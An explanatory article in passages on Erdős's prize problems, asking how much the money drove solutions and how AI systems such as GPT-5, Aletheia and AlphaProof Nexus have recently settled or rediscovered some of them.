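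The remaining problem is to bound the size of sets that have no run of length k. Let r(N) be the largest possible size of such a set among N consecutive numbers. The set has at most r(2^j) members from 2^j up to 2^(j+1), each with a reciprocal of at most 1/2^j, so together they add at most r(2^j)/2^j to the sum. If r(N) were at most about N/(log N × (log log N)²), this would be at most about 1/(j × (log j)²), and the sum of those terms over all j is finite. Proving that bound for every k would therefore win the $5,000. A bound of N/log N would be slightly too weak, because the terms 1/j add up to infinity.

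According to Bloom's database, Erdős Problems, Bloom and Olof Sisask passed the threshold for three-term progressions, and Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka have since gone far beyond it. For four-term progressions the best estimate is N/(log N)^c for some small c, and for longer progressions it is weaker still. MathWorld's *Erdős-Turán Conjecture*, citing the database as of 1 October 2026, still lists the problem as open. It also lists an offer of only $3,000, and another of $10,000 for an accurate formula for r(N) in the three-term case. If that second offer is genuine, the $10,000 prime-gap prize was only the joint largest.

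### Large gaps between primes ($10,000)

Near a large number X, successive primes are on average about log X apart, where log is the natural logarithm. The prize concerned the largest gaps. The standard way to build a long gap is to cover a stretch of numbers with multiples of small primes. For example, the primes 2, 3 and 5 are enough to cover a stretch of five numbers. Among the numbers from 1 to 5, 1, 3 and 5 are odd, 2 and 5 leave remainder 2 on division by 3, and 4 leaves remainder 4 on division by 5. Adding 31 turns the numbers in these three classes into multiples of 2, 3 and 5 respectively, so 32, 33, 34, 35 and 36 are all composite.

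In general, if you can choose one remainder for each prime up to y so that the chosen classes cover all the numbers from 1 to L, the same trick gives L composite numbers in a row somewhere near e^y. The average gap there is about y, so the aim is to make L much larger than y. In 1938 Robert Rankin managed a fixed multiple of

log X × (log log X × log log log log X) / (log log log X)².

For the next 76 years people improved only the constant in front, from 1/3 to about 3.56. Erdős offered $10,000 for a proof that the constant could be arbitrarily large.

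The formula gives a gap only slightly larger than the average. For a number X with a thousand digits, the terms after "log X" multiply to about 1.3. Most mathematicians expect the true largest gap to be around (log X)², which would be about 2,300 times the average for the same X. The answer to the prize question therefore mattered little in itself, and the question was interesting mainly because it was unclear why 76 years of effort had improved only a constant.

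Two proofs appeared in August 2014. Ford, Green and colleagues (2014), in *Large gaps between consecutive prime numbers*, chose their remainders partly at random, so that the classes covered many primes at once. To show that this was possible, they relied on results about the existence and distribution of long progressions of primes, which had grown out of Szemerédi's theorem. James Maynard, working separately, adapted methods he had developed for *small* gaps between primes.

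The two teams then worked together on *Long gaps between primes* (Ford, Green and colleagues, 2017), which removed one of the two factors of log log log X from the denominator of Rankin's formula. Its main new ingredient generalises a theorem from combinatorics about covering nearly all of a large collection of points with small sets that hardly overlap. The proof picks the sets in many small random batches, known as nibbles. *Chains of large gaps between primes*, by Ford, Maynard and Tao, combined the argument with an older method to get any fixed number of large gaps in a row. Later papers that Math-Net.Ru lists as citing the joint paper include one on gaps between the values of quadratic expressions and one on random models of the primes. This follow-up is much narrower than the work that followed Szemerédi's result, and much of it still concerns gaps.

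### Sequences of +1s and −1s ($500)

The discrepancy problem concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. Erdős conjectured that for any such sequence and any bound, there is a step d for which the running total of every d-th term gets farther from zero than the bound.

In any sequence of twelve terms, some total must fall outside the range from −1 to 1. If every total stayed within it, the total of an even number of terms would have to be 0, because it is always even. For every step, the terms would then cancel in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Suppose term 1 is +1. Step 1 makes term 2 equal −1, and step 2 then makes term 4 equal +1, so term 3 is −1. Step 3 makes term 6 equal +1, so term 5 is −1. Step 5 makes term 10 equal +1, so term 9 is −1. But step 6 makes term 12 equal −1, and step 3 pairs term 9 with term 12, so term 9 must also be +1, which is a contradiction.

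Larger limits are much harder because some sequences come very close to balancing. In one example, each term depends on the last nonzero digit of its position in base 3, and is +1 if that digit is 1 and −1 if it is 2. With step 1, the total after n terms is the number of 1s in n written in base 3, and other steps give the same totals up to sign. These totals grow without limit, but only about as fast as the number of digits in n. Erdős later conjectured that no sequence does essentially better, a stronger claim that Tao's proof does not settle.

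In January 2010 Gowers and others took up the problem as Polymath5, an open collaboration on blogs and a wiki. They did not solve it, but they reduced it to the case of multiplicative sequences of complex numbers, in which the term at position ab is the product of the terms at a and b. They also worked out how to handle the sequences that closely imitate a repeating pattern.

AMS's *That Time Terrence Tao Won $500 From Paul Erdős* (2015) credits Tao's solution to his work on "a totally different problem", the Elliott conjecture. Roughly, the Elliott conjecture is that the values of a multiplicative sequence at neighbouring positions are unrelated unless the sequence imitates a simple pattern. On 11 September 2015 Tao posted an argument deducing Erdős's conjecture from Elliott's. A week later he posted a proof of an averaged version of Elliott's conjecture for pairs of positions, which was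 enough to prove Erdős's. The full Elliott conjecture is still open.

Polymath5 supplied the first and last steps in the proof of the Erdős discrepancy problem, and Tao supplied the middle. Gowers, quoted by the AMS, thought the project's influence was wider than this but hard to pin down, since other people's remarks often gave him ideas with no visible connection to what they had written. Tao's step, a theorem about pairs, is the part that number theorists have since built on, and he and Joni Teräväinen later extended it to some longer patterns. The theorem mattered in its own right, so the discrepancy problem gave Tao a use for a new tool and a reason to finish it quickly, whereas Szemerédi had to invent a new tool to solve his problem.

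### Distances between points in the plane ($500)

The problem is to find the smallest possible number of different distances between n points in the plane. In a square grid with unit spacing, the square of every distance has the form a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers. Numbers of this form become gradually rarer, so a grid of n points has only about n/√(log n) different distances. Erdős proved in 1946 that every arrangement has at least a fixed multiple of √n. If there are t different distances and P and Q are two of the points, every other point lies on one of t circles around P and on one of t circles around Q. Two circles with different centres meet in at most two points, so there are at most 2t² other points, and t is at least about 0.7√n.

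According to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdos Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), many papers raised the lower bound over decades, each with some new idea, until in 2005 three authors observed that the existing methods could never get beyond about n^(8/9). Guth and Katz (2010) had to change the question to prove, in *On the Erdos distinct distance problem in the plane*, that there are always at least cn/log n distinct distances, for some constant c.

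If n points have only t different distances between them, many pairs must share a distance, so there are at least about n⁴/t quadruples (p, q, r, s) in which p and q are as far apart as r and s. For each quadruple, some rotation or shift of the plane carries p to r and q to s. These movements form a three-dimensional space, in which those that carry p to r make up a line. There are n² such lines, one for each choice of p and r, and each quadruple gives a place where two of them cross. The remaining problem is to show that these lines can't cross too often.

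Guth and Katz used a polynomial to bound the number of crossings. They chose one of fairly low degree whose zero surface cuts space into cells, each containing about the same number of crossings. A line that does not lie in the surface meets it at most as many times as the degree, so it enters few cells, and simple counting bounds the crossings within each cell. For crossings on the surface itself, they used algebra to limit how many lines the surface can contain. Together, these bounds give at most about n³ × log n crossings, so t is at least about n/log n.

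The Clay Mathematics Institute's *2015 Clay Research Award* (2015) describes Guth and Katz's result on distinct distances as a spectacular breakthrough. The polynomial method has since spread well beyond distance problems, and Guth used it on the restriction problem, a central question in Fourier analysis. Indiana University (2011), where Katz then worked, announced that the two had solved Erdős's problem. In November 2025, however, Bloom's database still listed it as open, "nearly solved", with $500 attached, because their lower bound is a factor of √(log n) below the number of distances in the grid. According to Computational Complexity, later papers credit Erdős with two different conjectures, one of which Guth and Katz did prove, but the 1946 paper they cite contains neither. The $500 therefore seems to be unpaid, and Graham's refusal to pay for Suk's near-solution suggests that he would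 have refused here too.

### A prize problem that led to little

In a 2015 paper, William Banks, Tristan Freiberg and Caroline Turnage-Butterbaugh settled the question about three rising or falling prime gaps, which Heath-Brown had presumed to be the easiest of its set. They used a theorem that Maynard and Tao had proved for other purposes. Under that theorem, for any long enough list of shifts that meets a mild condition, adding the shifts to n gives at least four primes for infinitely many n.

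The proof uses the shifts 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Any four of these numbers in increasing order have rising gaps, because each is at least double the one before. A suitable choice of remainders makes all the other numbers between the four primes composite, so the primes are consecutive. Subtracting the powers of 2 instead of adding them gives falling gaps. The argument is neat and extends directly to longer chains of gaps, but all the difficulty was in the theorem it started from, so someone who wanted to use these ideas elsewhere would go back to Maynard and Tao.

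The best sign that a solution has led somewhere is probably that people use its method on unrelated questions. Citation counts are a rougher guide, since many citations come from variants of the same problem. The solver's own opinion is also useful. Kovač settled a question from Erdős and Graham, for which no prize is recorded, about approximating numbers from below by sums of different unit fractions. The greedy method always takes the largest fraction that keeps the sum below the number. With two fractions, it gives 1/3 + 1/9 for 11/24, but 1/4 + 1/5 is closer. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for almost every number, the greedy choice is eventually the best one, and Kovač showed that for almost every number it is not. Another mathematician refined the result and a newsletter wrote it up, but Kovač called it "probably not a part of a bigger research program".

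The size of a prize was a poor guide to how influential the solution would be. Erdős offered $100 for a proof that n points, at most n−k of them on any one line, always determine at least a fixed multiple of kn lines. József Beck solved the problem in 1983, as did Szemerédi and William Trotter. The Szemerédi–Trotter theorem, which limits how often n points can lie on n lines, is now a standard tool in several fields, and Guth and Katz's count of crossings in space grew out of it.

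### Do isolated problems add up?

Many mathematicians have doubted that results like these form a real field of mathematics. MacTutor quotes a mild version of this doubt, which Jean Dieudonné wrote for the French group Bourbaki in 1982: "We have not begun to understand the relationship between combinatorics and conceptual mathematics."

Gowers wrote his essay around 2000 in reply to such doubts. He took his standard of success from Michael Atiyah, a leading theorist, who argued that mathematicians produce too much for anyone to remember, so the results that last are those later generations can organise and explain briefly. Deep general theorems organise algebraic geometry, but combinatorics has few of them and looks like a collection of unrelated puzzles.

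Gowers's answer is that vague but powerful principles do the same job. His main example comes from Erdős's 1947 lower bound for the Ramsey numbers, whose proof he remembers as colouring the links at random and doing the obvious calculation. The bound has few direct applications, but the proof illustrates a principle that makes other problems easy: a random choice is often close to the best when the constraints push towards evenness. For example, suppose you want to find as many subsets of n objects as possible, with any two differing in at least n/3 places. This looks hopeless without the principle, but with it you quickly see that the number grows exponentially. Gowers also cites Szemerédi's lemma, in the form "all graphs are basically made out of a few random-like pieces". He argues that results in combinatorics may not depend on each other logically, but often nobody could have found one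 without the ideas in the proof of another, and these chains can be long.

He also explains why an odd little question can matter for more than its answer. People who work in an area keep running into the same difficulty, can't state it precisely, and settle on a particular problem that contains it.

The 2013 blog post takes the opposite side. Its author, a mathematician writing under the pseudonym Sowa, holds that definitions matter more than proofs and proofs more than theorems. He sees the field of Erdős and Szemerédi as convoluted combinations of familiar pieces, and he expects it to end up as a forgotten pile of Olympiad problems unless it develops real concepts. The combinatorialist in the comments replied that the regularity lemma *is* conceptual, since it is easy to prove once you have the right definition, which nobody had thought of before. Sowa agreed that the lemma was probably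 more important than the theorem, but he regarded its definitions as tools for one proof and its generalisations. He had planned to teach it in a graduate course but gave up when he found that it would take over the whole term.

The evidence from the four problems mostly favours Gowers, though not evenly:

- **Evenly spaced numbers.** This is his best case. People use the lemma far from progressions, and the work that followed the theorem fed into the prime-gap proof. But Sowa can fairly point out that Furstenberg's proof, the most conceptual one, came from outside combinatorics.
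- **Prime gaps.** A principle about random covering moved from combinatorics into number theory, as Gowers would predict.
- **Signs.** Tao's solution fits Gowers less well, since it rests on a general theorem in number theory, in the ordinary logical way.
- **Distances.** The n^(8/9) barrier was a recurring difficulty of exactly the kind Gowers describes, and the method that broke it came from algebra.

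None of the four looks like a collection of Olympiad problems. But they are famous because so much came of them, so they can't show how often Erdős problems are this fruitful. Gowers himself accepts that people will completely forget many results in combinatorics, as in every other branch of mathematics.

A prediction made beforehand is better evidence. In the essay, Gowers said he had spent many months trying without success to improve the upper bound for the Ramsey numbers, which was then still close to 4^k. He wrote that a solution was "almost bound to introduce a major new technique". The 2023 proof did introduce one, a step-by-step procedure that builds a single-coloured group of points together with many outside points joined to it in the same colour. This is only one prediction, but Gowers made it more than twenty years before the proof, and he based it on knowing why the existing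 methods failed.

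## How much of this did the money cause?

Szemerédi's regularity lemma came out of work on a problem for which Erdős had offered $1,000, but Szemerédi might have worked on it without the prize. A prize can pay people for their time, indicate how hard a problem is, honour whoever solves it, or draw attention to it. Paying for time takes a large sum, while a token sum may be enough for the other three. So a funder choosing between $100 and $10,000 needs to know which of these effects Erdős's prizes had.

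### Pay

The best testimony that anybody wanted the money comes from Graham, who told Quanta Magazine that Szemerédi took on the conjecture about evenly spaced numbers because "he said he could certainly use the money". Szemerédi lived in Hungary, where $1,000 bought much more than in the United States. But Graham was recalling Szemerédi's remark more than forty years later, and we can't tell from it whether Szemerédi would have worked on the problem without the prize. He had already published a proof for runs of four in 1969, five years before Erdős paid him.

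Erdős joked that his offer for the value of the Ramsey limit probably broke the minimum wage act. The prize is usually listed as $250, which covered about 75 hours at the US minimum wage of the time, $3.35 an hour. Nobody has found the value in the four decades since. Five mathematicians won the $10,000 prize for large prime gaps, which would be $2,000 each if they split it equally.

These sums also overstate the pay, because people who try and fail get nothing. Someone with a 5% chance of solving a $500 problem in a year of work would earn $25 on average. According to The Conversation, Erdős was notorious for reducing a prize if he did not like the proof, but he could also be generous, as when he gave Kahn $100 for a near-miss.

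The timing of the solutions doesn't fit the idea that the prizes caused them either. The prime-gap offer had stood for at least 18 years when two groups solved the problem in the same month, each using methods that hadn't existed when Erdős made the offer. Tao solved the discrepancy problem within weeks of seeing its connection to his other work. If lack of money had been the obstacle, there would be no obvious reason for solutions to arrive just when the tools did.

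There are also stories of solvers who framed Erdős's cheques instead of cashing them. Even if they are true, they describe what people did after solving a problem, not why they started working on it.

### Difficulty

A prize can show that a problem is harder than its short statement suggests. A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair of sets has the same elements in common. Erdős and Richard Rado conjectured that for every k there is a constant c such that any collection of at least c^n sets, each with n elements, contains a sunflower made of k of them. According to the notes in Erdős Problems, Erdős offered $1,000 for settling the case of three sets alone, and wrote, "I really do not see why this question is so difficult." Without the prize to indicate that Erdős and others had already failed to settle it, a student might take the conjecture for a homework exercise.

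A large prize can also drive people away by signalling that a problem is hard. In his slides, Kovač asks whether Erdős problems are good for starting a career and answers "Probably no". He quotes Tao's advice to young mathematicians to spend most of their time on more feasible problems, and anyone who follows that advice should treat a large prize as a reason to work on something else. The signal saves people from wasting time, but it doesn't necessarily bring in more workers.

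It is also only one man's opinion. When Adamczewski and Bloom chose 65 of the 652 open problems for their benchmark, Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting ones. His selection includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, and it leaves out some with large prizes. He calls it "very personal and subjective", so the mismatch doesn't prove that Erdős set the prizes badly, but experts can evidently disagree about which problems matter.

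Prizes can rank problems only if the amounts differ. *Open problems with monetary rewards*, the abstract of a talk, describes a list by the Princeton mathematician John Conway, who offered $1,000 for each problem on it. His offer might attract someone to the list, but it didn't indicate which problem to try first.

### Honour

In *The $25 problem*, the mathematician Lee Woo Young writes that the money was never the point and that solving one of Erdős's problems was itself an honour. Most mathematicians probably agree, but Lee writes as an admirer and doesn't quote anyone who solved one.

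The payers' behavior is somewhat better evidence. Kahn's $100 and Graham's wish to reward Suk "somehow" make more sense as recognition than as wages, since neither Kahn nor Suk had met the terms of the offer. Grigori Perelman declined a much larger prize, the Clay Institute's million dollars for the Poincaré conjecture, so a top solver can do without the money.

It is harder to say how much the prize added to the honour of the proof. Szemerédi's theorem would have been just as famous without the $1,000. For a $25 problem that few people had heard of, a cheque from Erdős himself may have been most of the recognition the solver got. The same $25 from an unknown funder might not confer much honour.

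### Attention

The Combinatorics Foundation describes rewards as "one of the ways" Erdős got people to work on his problems, and says it honours them to encourage more work. The foundation probably wouldn't pay the rewards if it thought they didn't encourage work, so its opinion isn't independent evidence that they do.

Bloom's database is a more concrete example. It includes every problem for which Erdős is on record as offering a prize, so a $25 offer he published in the 1970s guaranteed that problem a place on the list where people now look for problems to work on, just as a $500 offer would have.

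### Did people solve the priced problems faster?

Most of the roughly 200 problems in Graham and Chung's 1998 book never carried a prize, so the three prizes they paid after it came out are a better return than they first appear. *All Problems*, the index of the website that grew out of the book, lists prizes for only 20 of its 170 entries.

| Topic | Problems | With a price |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey theory | 40 | 7 |
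| Extremal graph theory (how many links a network can have while avoiding some pattern) | 40 | 5 |
| Colouring, packing and covering | 25 | 0 |
| Random graphs and counting graphs | 16 | 1 |
| Hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) | 35 | 4 |
| Infinite graphs | 14 | 3 |

The index omits at least one prize, the $500 for the happy ending problem. Including it, there are about 21 prizes, worth roughly $6,700 in total if you count the higher figure wherever a prize has two. Three of the 21 were paid in the 19 years to 2017, or about 0.8% a year.

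For comparison, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) uses a simple model in which any open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved each year. At that rate, mathematicians would have settled three or four of the 21. They therefore solved the graph problems with prizes at about the ordinary pace, with no visible sign of the money speeding them up. This is weak evidence, though. With only three payments, the true rate could easily be half or double 1%. The 1% rate also comes from conjectures well known enough for their dates to be on record, which many of Erdős's were not. And the 1998 book collected problems that were still open, so it leaves out every prize Erdős had already paid.

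A direct comparison with the 150 problems without prizes would be better, but the index doesn't allow one because its record of solved problems is incomplete. Its editors mark only one problem as proved, a $100 question that Linyuan Lu settled in 2008, and have not marked the $250 problem that Mattheus and Verstraete proved in 2023.

Even a perfect count wouldn't isolate the effect of the money, because Erdős didn't choose at random which problems to price. He tended to offer prizes for problems that he thought important and had failed to solve himself. Their difficulty would make them less likely to be solved, while their importance would attract people who didn't care about the prize, so priced problems could be solved more or less often than the others, whatever effect the money had. The database adds another bias, because Bloom is selective only about which unpriced problems to include.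 Its overall share of resolved problems (47% in the October 2026 snapshot from Willems) is therefore not a fair baseline.

To separate the effect of the money from other causes, someone could take a batch of similar problems and choose at random which ones get a prize. Erdős never did this, and it would take a very large batch to learn much. Suppose someone put $500 on twenty of forty similar conjectures, and each had a 1% chance a year of being solved without a prize. After ten years you would expect about two solutions in each group if the money did nothing. If the money doubled the rate, you would expect nearly four in the group with prizes, but chance alone often produces a difference that large.

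### What else Erdős did

Erdős also delivered his problems in person. Lee reports that he travelled to more than 22 countries and had more than 500 co-authors, and MacTutor's *Paul Erdős* describes a life "devoted exclusively to seeking out and solving good mathematical problems". He could take a question to the mathematician whose methods suited it and stay to work on it. He had a good deal more collaboration than his prizes can account for.

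Erdős also contributed methods. Scientific American's *This Nomadic Eccentric Was the Most Prolific Mathematician in History* credits him with pioneering the kind of random-choice argument behind his 1947 bound on the Ramsey numbers. People who took up his questions often had a way to start, and perhaps a partial result to improve.

The questions themselves are another possible cause. Erdős, quoted by Kovač, held that a well-chosen problem can "isolate an essential difficulty in a particular area" and serve as a benchmark for progress there. Many of his problems could also be explained in a minute, so they spread easily. But shortness can't have been enough, because Epoch AI points out that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention from mathematicians.

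Part of this was luck. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson, also cited in Kovač's slides, said in 2018 that the reputation of Erdős and of discrete mathematics had soared in the past decade, partly because of computer science. By then Erdős had been dead for more than twenty years, and inflation had reduced the value of his prizes.

Erdős's death in 1996 partly separates the effect of the money from his personal influence. His visits stopped, but the offers remained open, and people claimed only a handful of them over the next twenty years. In 2023, Bloom put the problems online without adding any money. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, write that Bloom's index "greatly facilitated" identifying and solving the problems and made many online collaborations possible. From January 2024 to August 2025, Bloom moved five or six problems a month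 from open to solved. From September 2025 to mid-October 2026, according to Willems, the total was 177, or about 13 a month.

The comparison is imperfect. The prize problems still open in 1996 were probably harder than those already solved, the database counts every kind of Erdős problem, and some of its changes only record that somebody found an old proof. AI systems also account for much of the recent increase. Still, a searchable list and better tools can explain why the pace changed, while the prizes can't, because they stayed the same throughout.

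### Lists without money

David Hilbert offered no money for the list of problems he presented in 1900, and mathematicians spent much of the next century on them. A list can therefore attract sustained work without prizes, but Erdős's problems might not have done as well without theirs. Hilbert was one of the most eminent mathematicians alive, and people would have read any list he wrote. A lesser-known person posing a single question might need to offer $25 to get people to consider it.

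The lists also contain different kinds of questions. Hilbert's included "further development in the calculus of variations", which, as Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* points out, would make no sense with a prize attached because nobody could say when it was finished. Anyone offering money has to leave such questions out. Large sums haven't visibly sped up progress on the questions that do fit, either. Mathematicians have settled only one of the Clay Institute's seven million-dollar problems since 2000, as Trefethen (2026) notes in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*.

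Kovač's own work is a closer comparison, because the problems are Erdős's. His slides cover seven that he and his co-authors settled at least in part, and list no prize for any of them. In one, Erdős and Graham asked whether every colouring of the plane with finitely many colours must contain a rectangle of area 1 whose corners are all the same colour. Kovač found a colouring with 25 colours that avoids this. He later proved positive results about related questions using tools from harmonic analysis that he had been developing for years. He advises others to connect a problem to their previous research, their "comfort zone". One mathematician's choices can't show how much the prizes mattered overall, but a solver who picks problems this way will care more about whether a question fits their research than whether it pays $50 or $500.

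### Choosing a sum

A funder therefore probably gains more by offering a small prize instead of none than by making a small prize several times larger. Even a small prize requires the funder to write down what counts as a solution, and it gives people a reason to list the question and repeat it. A prize five times larger would still be far below a wage for the work. The larger sum does matter to people for whom a few thousand dollars is a lot, such as students and researchers in poorer countries, and Szemerédi may have been one of them.

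Setting different prices for different problems makes sense only if the funder has tried the problems or knows people who have. Hilbert thought it was often impossible to judge a problem's value in advance, because that value depends on what science gains from the problem. A funder without Erdős's experience might do better to pay a flat rate, as Conway did, than to publish an arbitrary ranking.

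Erdős never offered a $100,000 prize, so his record can't show what one would do. It also doesn't support funding a few large prizes by cutting back on finding good questions, keeping the list up to date and talking to the people who might answer them. With $10,000, a funder would probably get more from twenty $200 prizes and $6,000 spent on that work than from one $10,000 prize.

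## What have AI systems done with the problems?

AI systems helped people find old solutions before they produced new ones. In October 2025, according to Scientific American, the Columbia University mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site. He began using ChatGPT as what Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) calls a "souped-up literature search". OpenAI staff then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. Bloom corrected them, explaining that GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions and that he had marked the problems open only because he didn't know of those papers. The announcement still drew far more people to the database, and Tao started a public wiki to track AI's contributions to each problem.

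Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, the two friends behind the claim about #333, began feeding the problems to GPT-5.2 in batches that December. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Price routinely asked for a solution, gave it to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until nothing seemed wrong.

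Their first attempt for which a literature search found no earlier solution was on #728, on 4 January 2026. The problem asks whether a!b! can divide n!(a+b−n)! when a+b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Read literally, it is trivial, because the two products are equal when a = n. GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version, and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, translated the proof into Lean and repaired some minor errors. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's judgment that the AI tools had solved the problem "more or less autonomously". He was more impressed by how quickly people could use AI tools to turn the Lean proof into a readable paper. Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

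Later that month Neel Somani used the same model on #281. Tao called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Before the end of January, Feng and colleagues listed #281 among the problems whose solutions were already in the literature. The model probably hadn't copied its proof, since Tao had found it "rather different" from earlier ones.

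Tao attached several warnings to his wiki. Erdős problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude", and when one has been open for fifty years, the most likely explanation is often that nobody seriously tried it. People also publicise successes but rarely report failures. Tao noticed that the more of the work the AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributed this partly to selection, since people can run an automated system over hundreds of obscure problems, some of them easy. In January he estimated that 1 or 2% of the open problems were simple enough for AI tools to solve with minimal help. A database of attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven showed a success rate in the same range.

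### Seven hundred problems at once

Feng and colleagues, the Google DeepMind-led team behind the correction to #333, had meanwhile counted their failures on the 700 open problems. Their system, Aletheia, is a research agent built on the Gemini model that checks its own answers. It marked 212 of them as possibly correct. Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then reviewed.

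Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, as described earlier, only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved the whole problem, apparently for the first time | #652, #1051 |
| Solved one part of a problem with several parts | #654, #935, #1040 |
| Found a proof that people later discovered in the literature | #397, #659, #1089 |
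| Pointed to a published solution | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 |

The run produced something new on five of the 700 problems, or 0.7%. The team had once counted nine, but the number fell as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. It may have fallen again, since by August Quanta Magazine was crediting them with four new solutions and nine old ones. The team judged that none of the five results deserved a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise. They considered only #1051, which concerns whether a certain kind of infinite sum must be irrational, slightly non-trivial.

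Aletheia's counterexample to #397 is a variant of a problem from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and saw no direct copying from the published solutions, but a model can absorb a solution in training and reproduce it without attribution, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". Lean does not detect this, because a copied proof is still valid.

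### Primitive sets and a search in Lean

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with the primes or {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each member n has the weight 1/(n log n). Problem #1196 asks whether the total weight of a primitive set whose members are all at least x is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. In spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model proved that the bound holds.

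A random walk shows why. The walk starts at a random number m below a very large limit, chosen with probability proportional to 1/m. At each step it divides its current number n by a prime power that divides n, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p/log n. These probabilities add up to 1. From 18, for example, the walk can divide by 2, 3 or 9, and log 2 + log 3 + log 3 = log 18. The chance that the walk passes through a large number a is about 1/(a log a), which is the weight of a. Every stop on the walk divides all the earlier stops, so one walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The chances for all the members therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights, apart from the small error in the approximation.

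Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the models' output. Barreto helped him find people who did, and in May the two of them published the result with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, and others. Bloom was surprised that until then most of the new solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though the large AI companies were interested in the problems.

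In May, a second Google DeepMind team reported on AlphaProof Nexus, a system that works in Lean from the start. Language models propose formal proofs, Lean reports any errors, and the models try again. In the full version, an evolutionary algorithm coordinates several agents searching in parallel, and a theorem prover trained by reinforcement learning fills in some of the steps. The system proved or disproved nine of the 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems the team tried, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, according to the Russian news report *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). A simpler agent that only alternates between a language model and Lean later solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

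The headline was "nine of 353", but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from only seven problems. The system unambiguously resolved four of these, #26, #125, #152 and #846. For #26 it disproved a weaker claim than Erdős's, which is a stronger result. On #741 it gave the two opposite answers described earlier, for two meanings of "density". It settled two of the three parts of #12, and for #138 it proved only a variant. Lean accepted all nine proofs, so the gap between nine and four is entirely due to which statements people had written down.

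### The unit distance problem (#90)

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be at distance exactly 1. Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, which keeps the count below a fixed multiple of n^(3/2). In 1984 Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3, and no one has lowered it since. Erdős showed that a square grid gives about n^(1+c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n but falls below n^1.001 once n is large enough. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He kept changing the prize for this problem, which the database lists at $500.

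Most experts believed him. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, attributes this partly to a 2025 theorem of Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann, which shows that for typical other ways of measuring distance in the plane, the count is at most about n log n. One warning sign was that Pavel Valtr had constructed an unusual way of measuring distance for which the count reaches n^(4/3), so any proof of Erdős's conjecture had to use something special about ordinary distance.

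On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and published a shorter version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. They proved that for some fixed ε > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances.

The construction is easiest to understand by first seeing why Erdős's grid produces many unit distances and what limits their number. In a grid with spacing 1, each point has twelve others at distance 5, four along the axes and eight of the type (3, 4). Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns these into unit distances. If you write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the step (3+4i)/5 has length 1 and keeps you on the shrunken grid. It comes from the prime 5, which factors as (2+i)(2−i), and dividing the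 first factor by the second gives (3+4i)/5. The primes 13, 17, 29 and so on factor in the same way, and each one you use at least doubles the number of available steps. But you must also shrink the grid by that prime, so you need more points to fill the same area. Each new prime is larger than the last and so requires more points for the same gain, which is why Erdős's exponent contains log log n.

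The counterexample replaces the numbers a + bi with number fields, larger systems of algebraic numbers in which you can still add, multiply and divide. In the fields that Alon and colleagues use, the prime 101 factors into f conjugate pairs, and f can be as large as you like. Each pair gives a new choice of step, but the denominators contain only powers of 101. The number of steps and the number of points both grow exponentially with f, so the number of steps is a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős had conjectured was impossible.

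A number in such a field has f complex coordinates instead of one. The construction takes a lattice (a regular grid) in this space and keeps the lattice points whose coordinates all lie within some radius R of zero. A step is a lattice vector whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. The construction then keeps only the first coordinate of each point, which puts the points in the plane, and any two points that were one step apart are now at distance exactly 1.

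Two problems could make the count too small. First, the "prime factors" in these fields are usually ideals, stand-ins for factors that may not exist as actual numbers, so not every combination of them gives a usable step. A pigeonhole argument shows that this reduces the count by at most a factor called the class number. Second, the lattice can become too sparse as the field grows. Both effects are limited if a quantity called the root discriminant stays bounded as f increases. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a criterion that guarantees infinite towers of fields with this property, and number theorists already knew how to make a chosen prime split completely in them.

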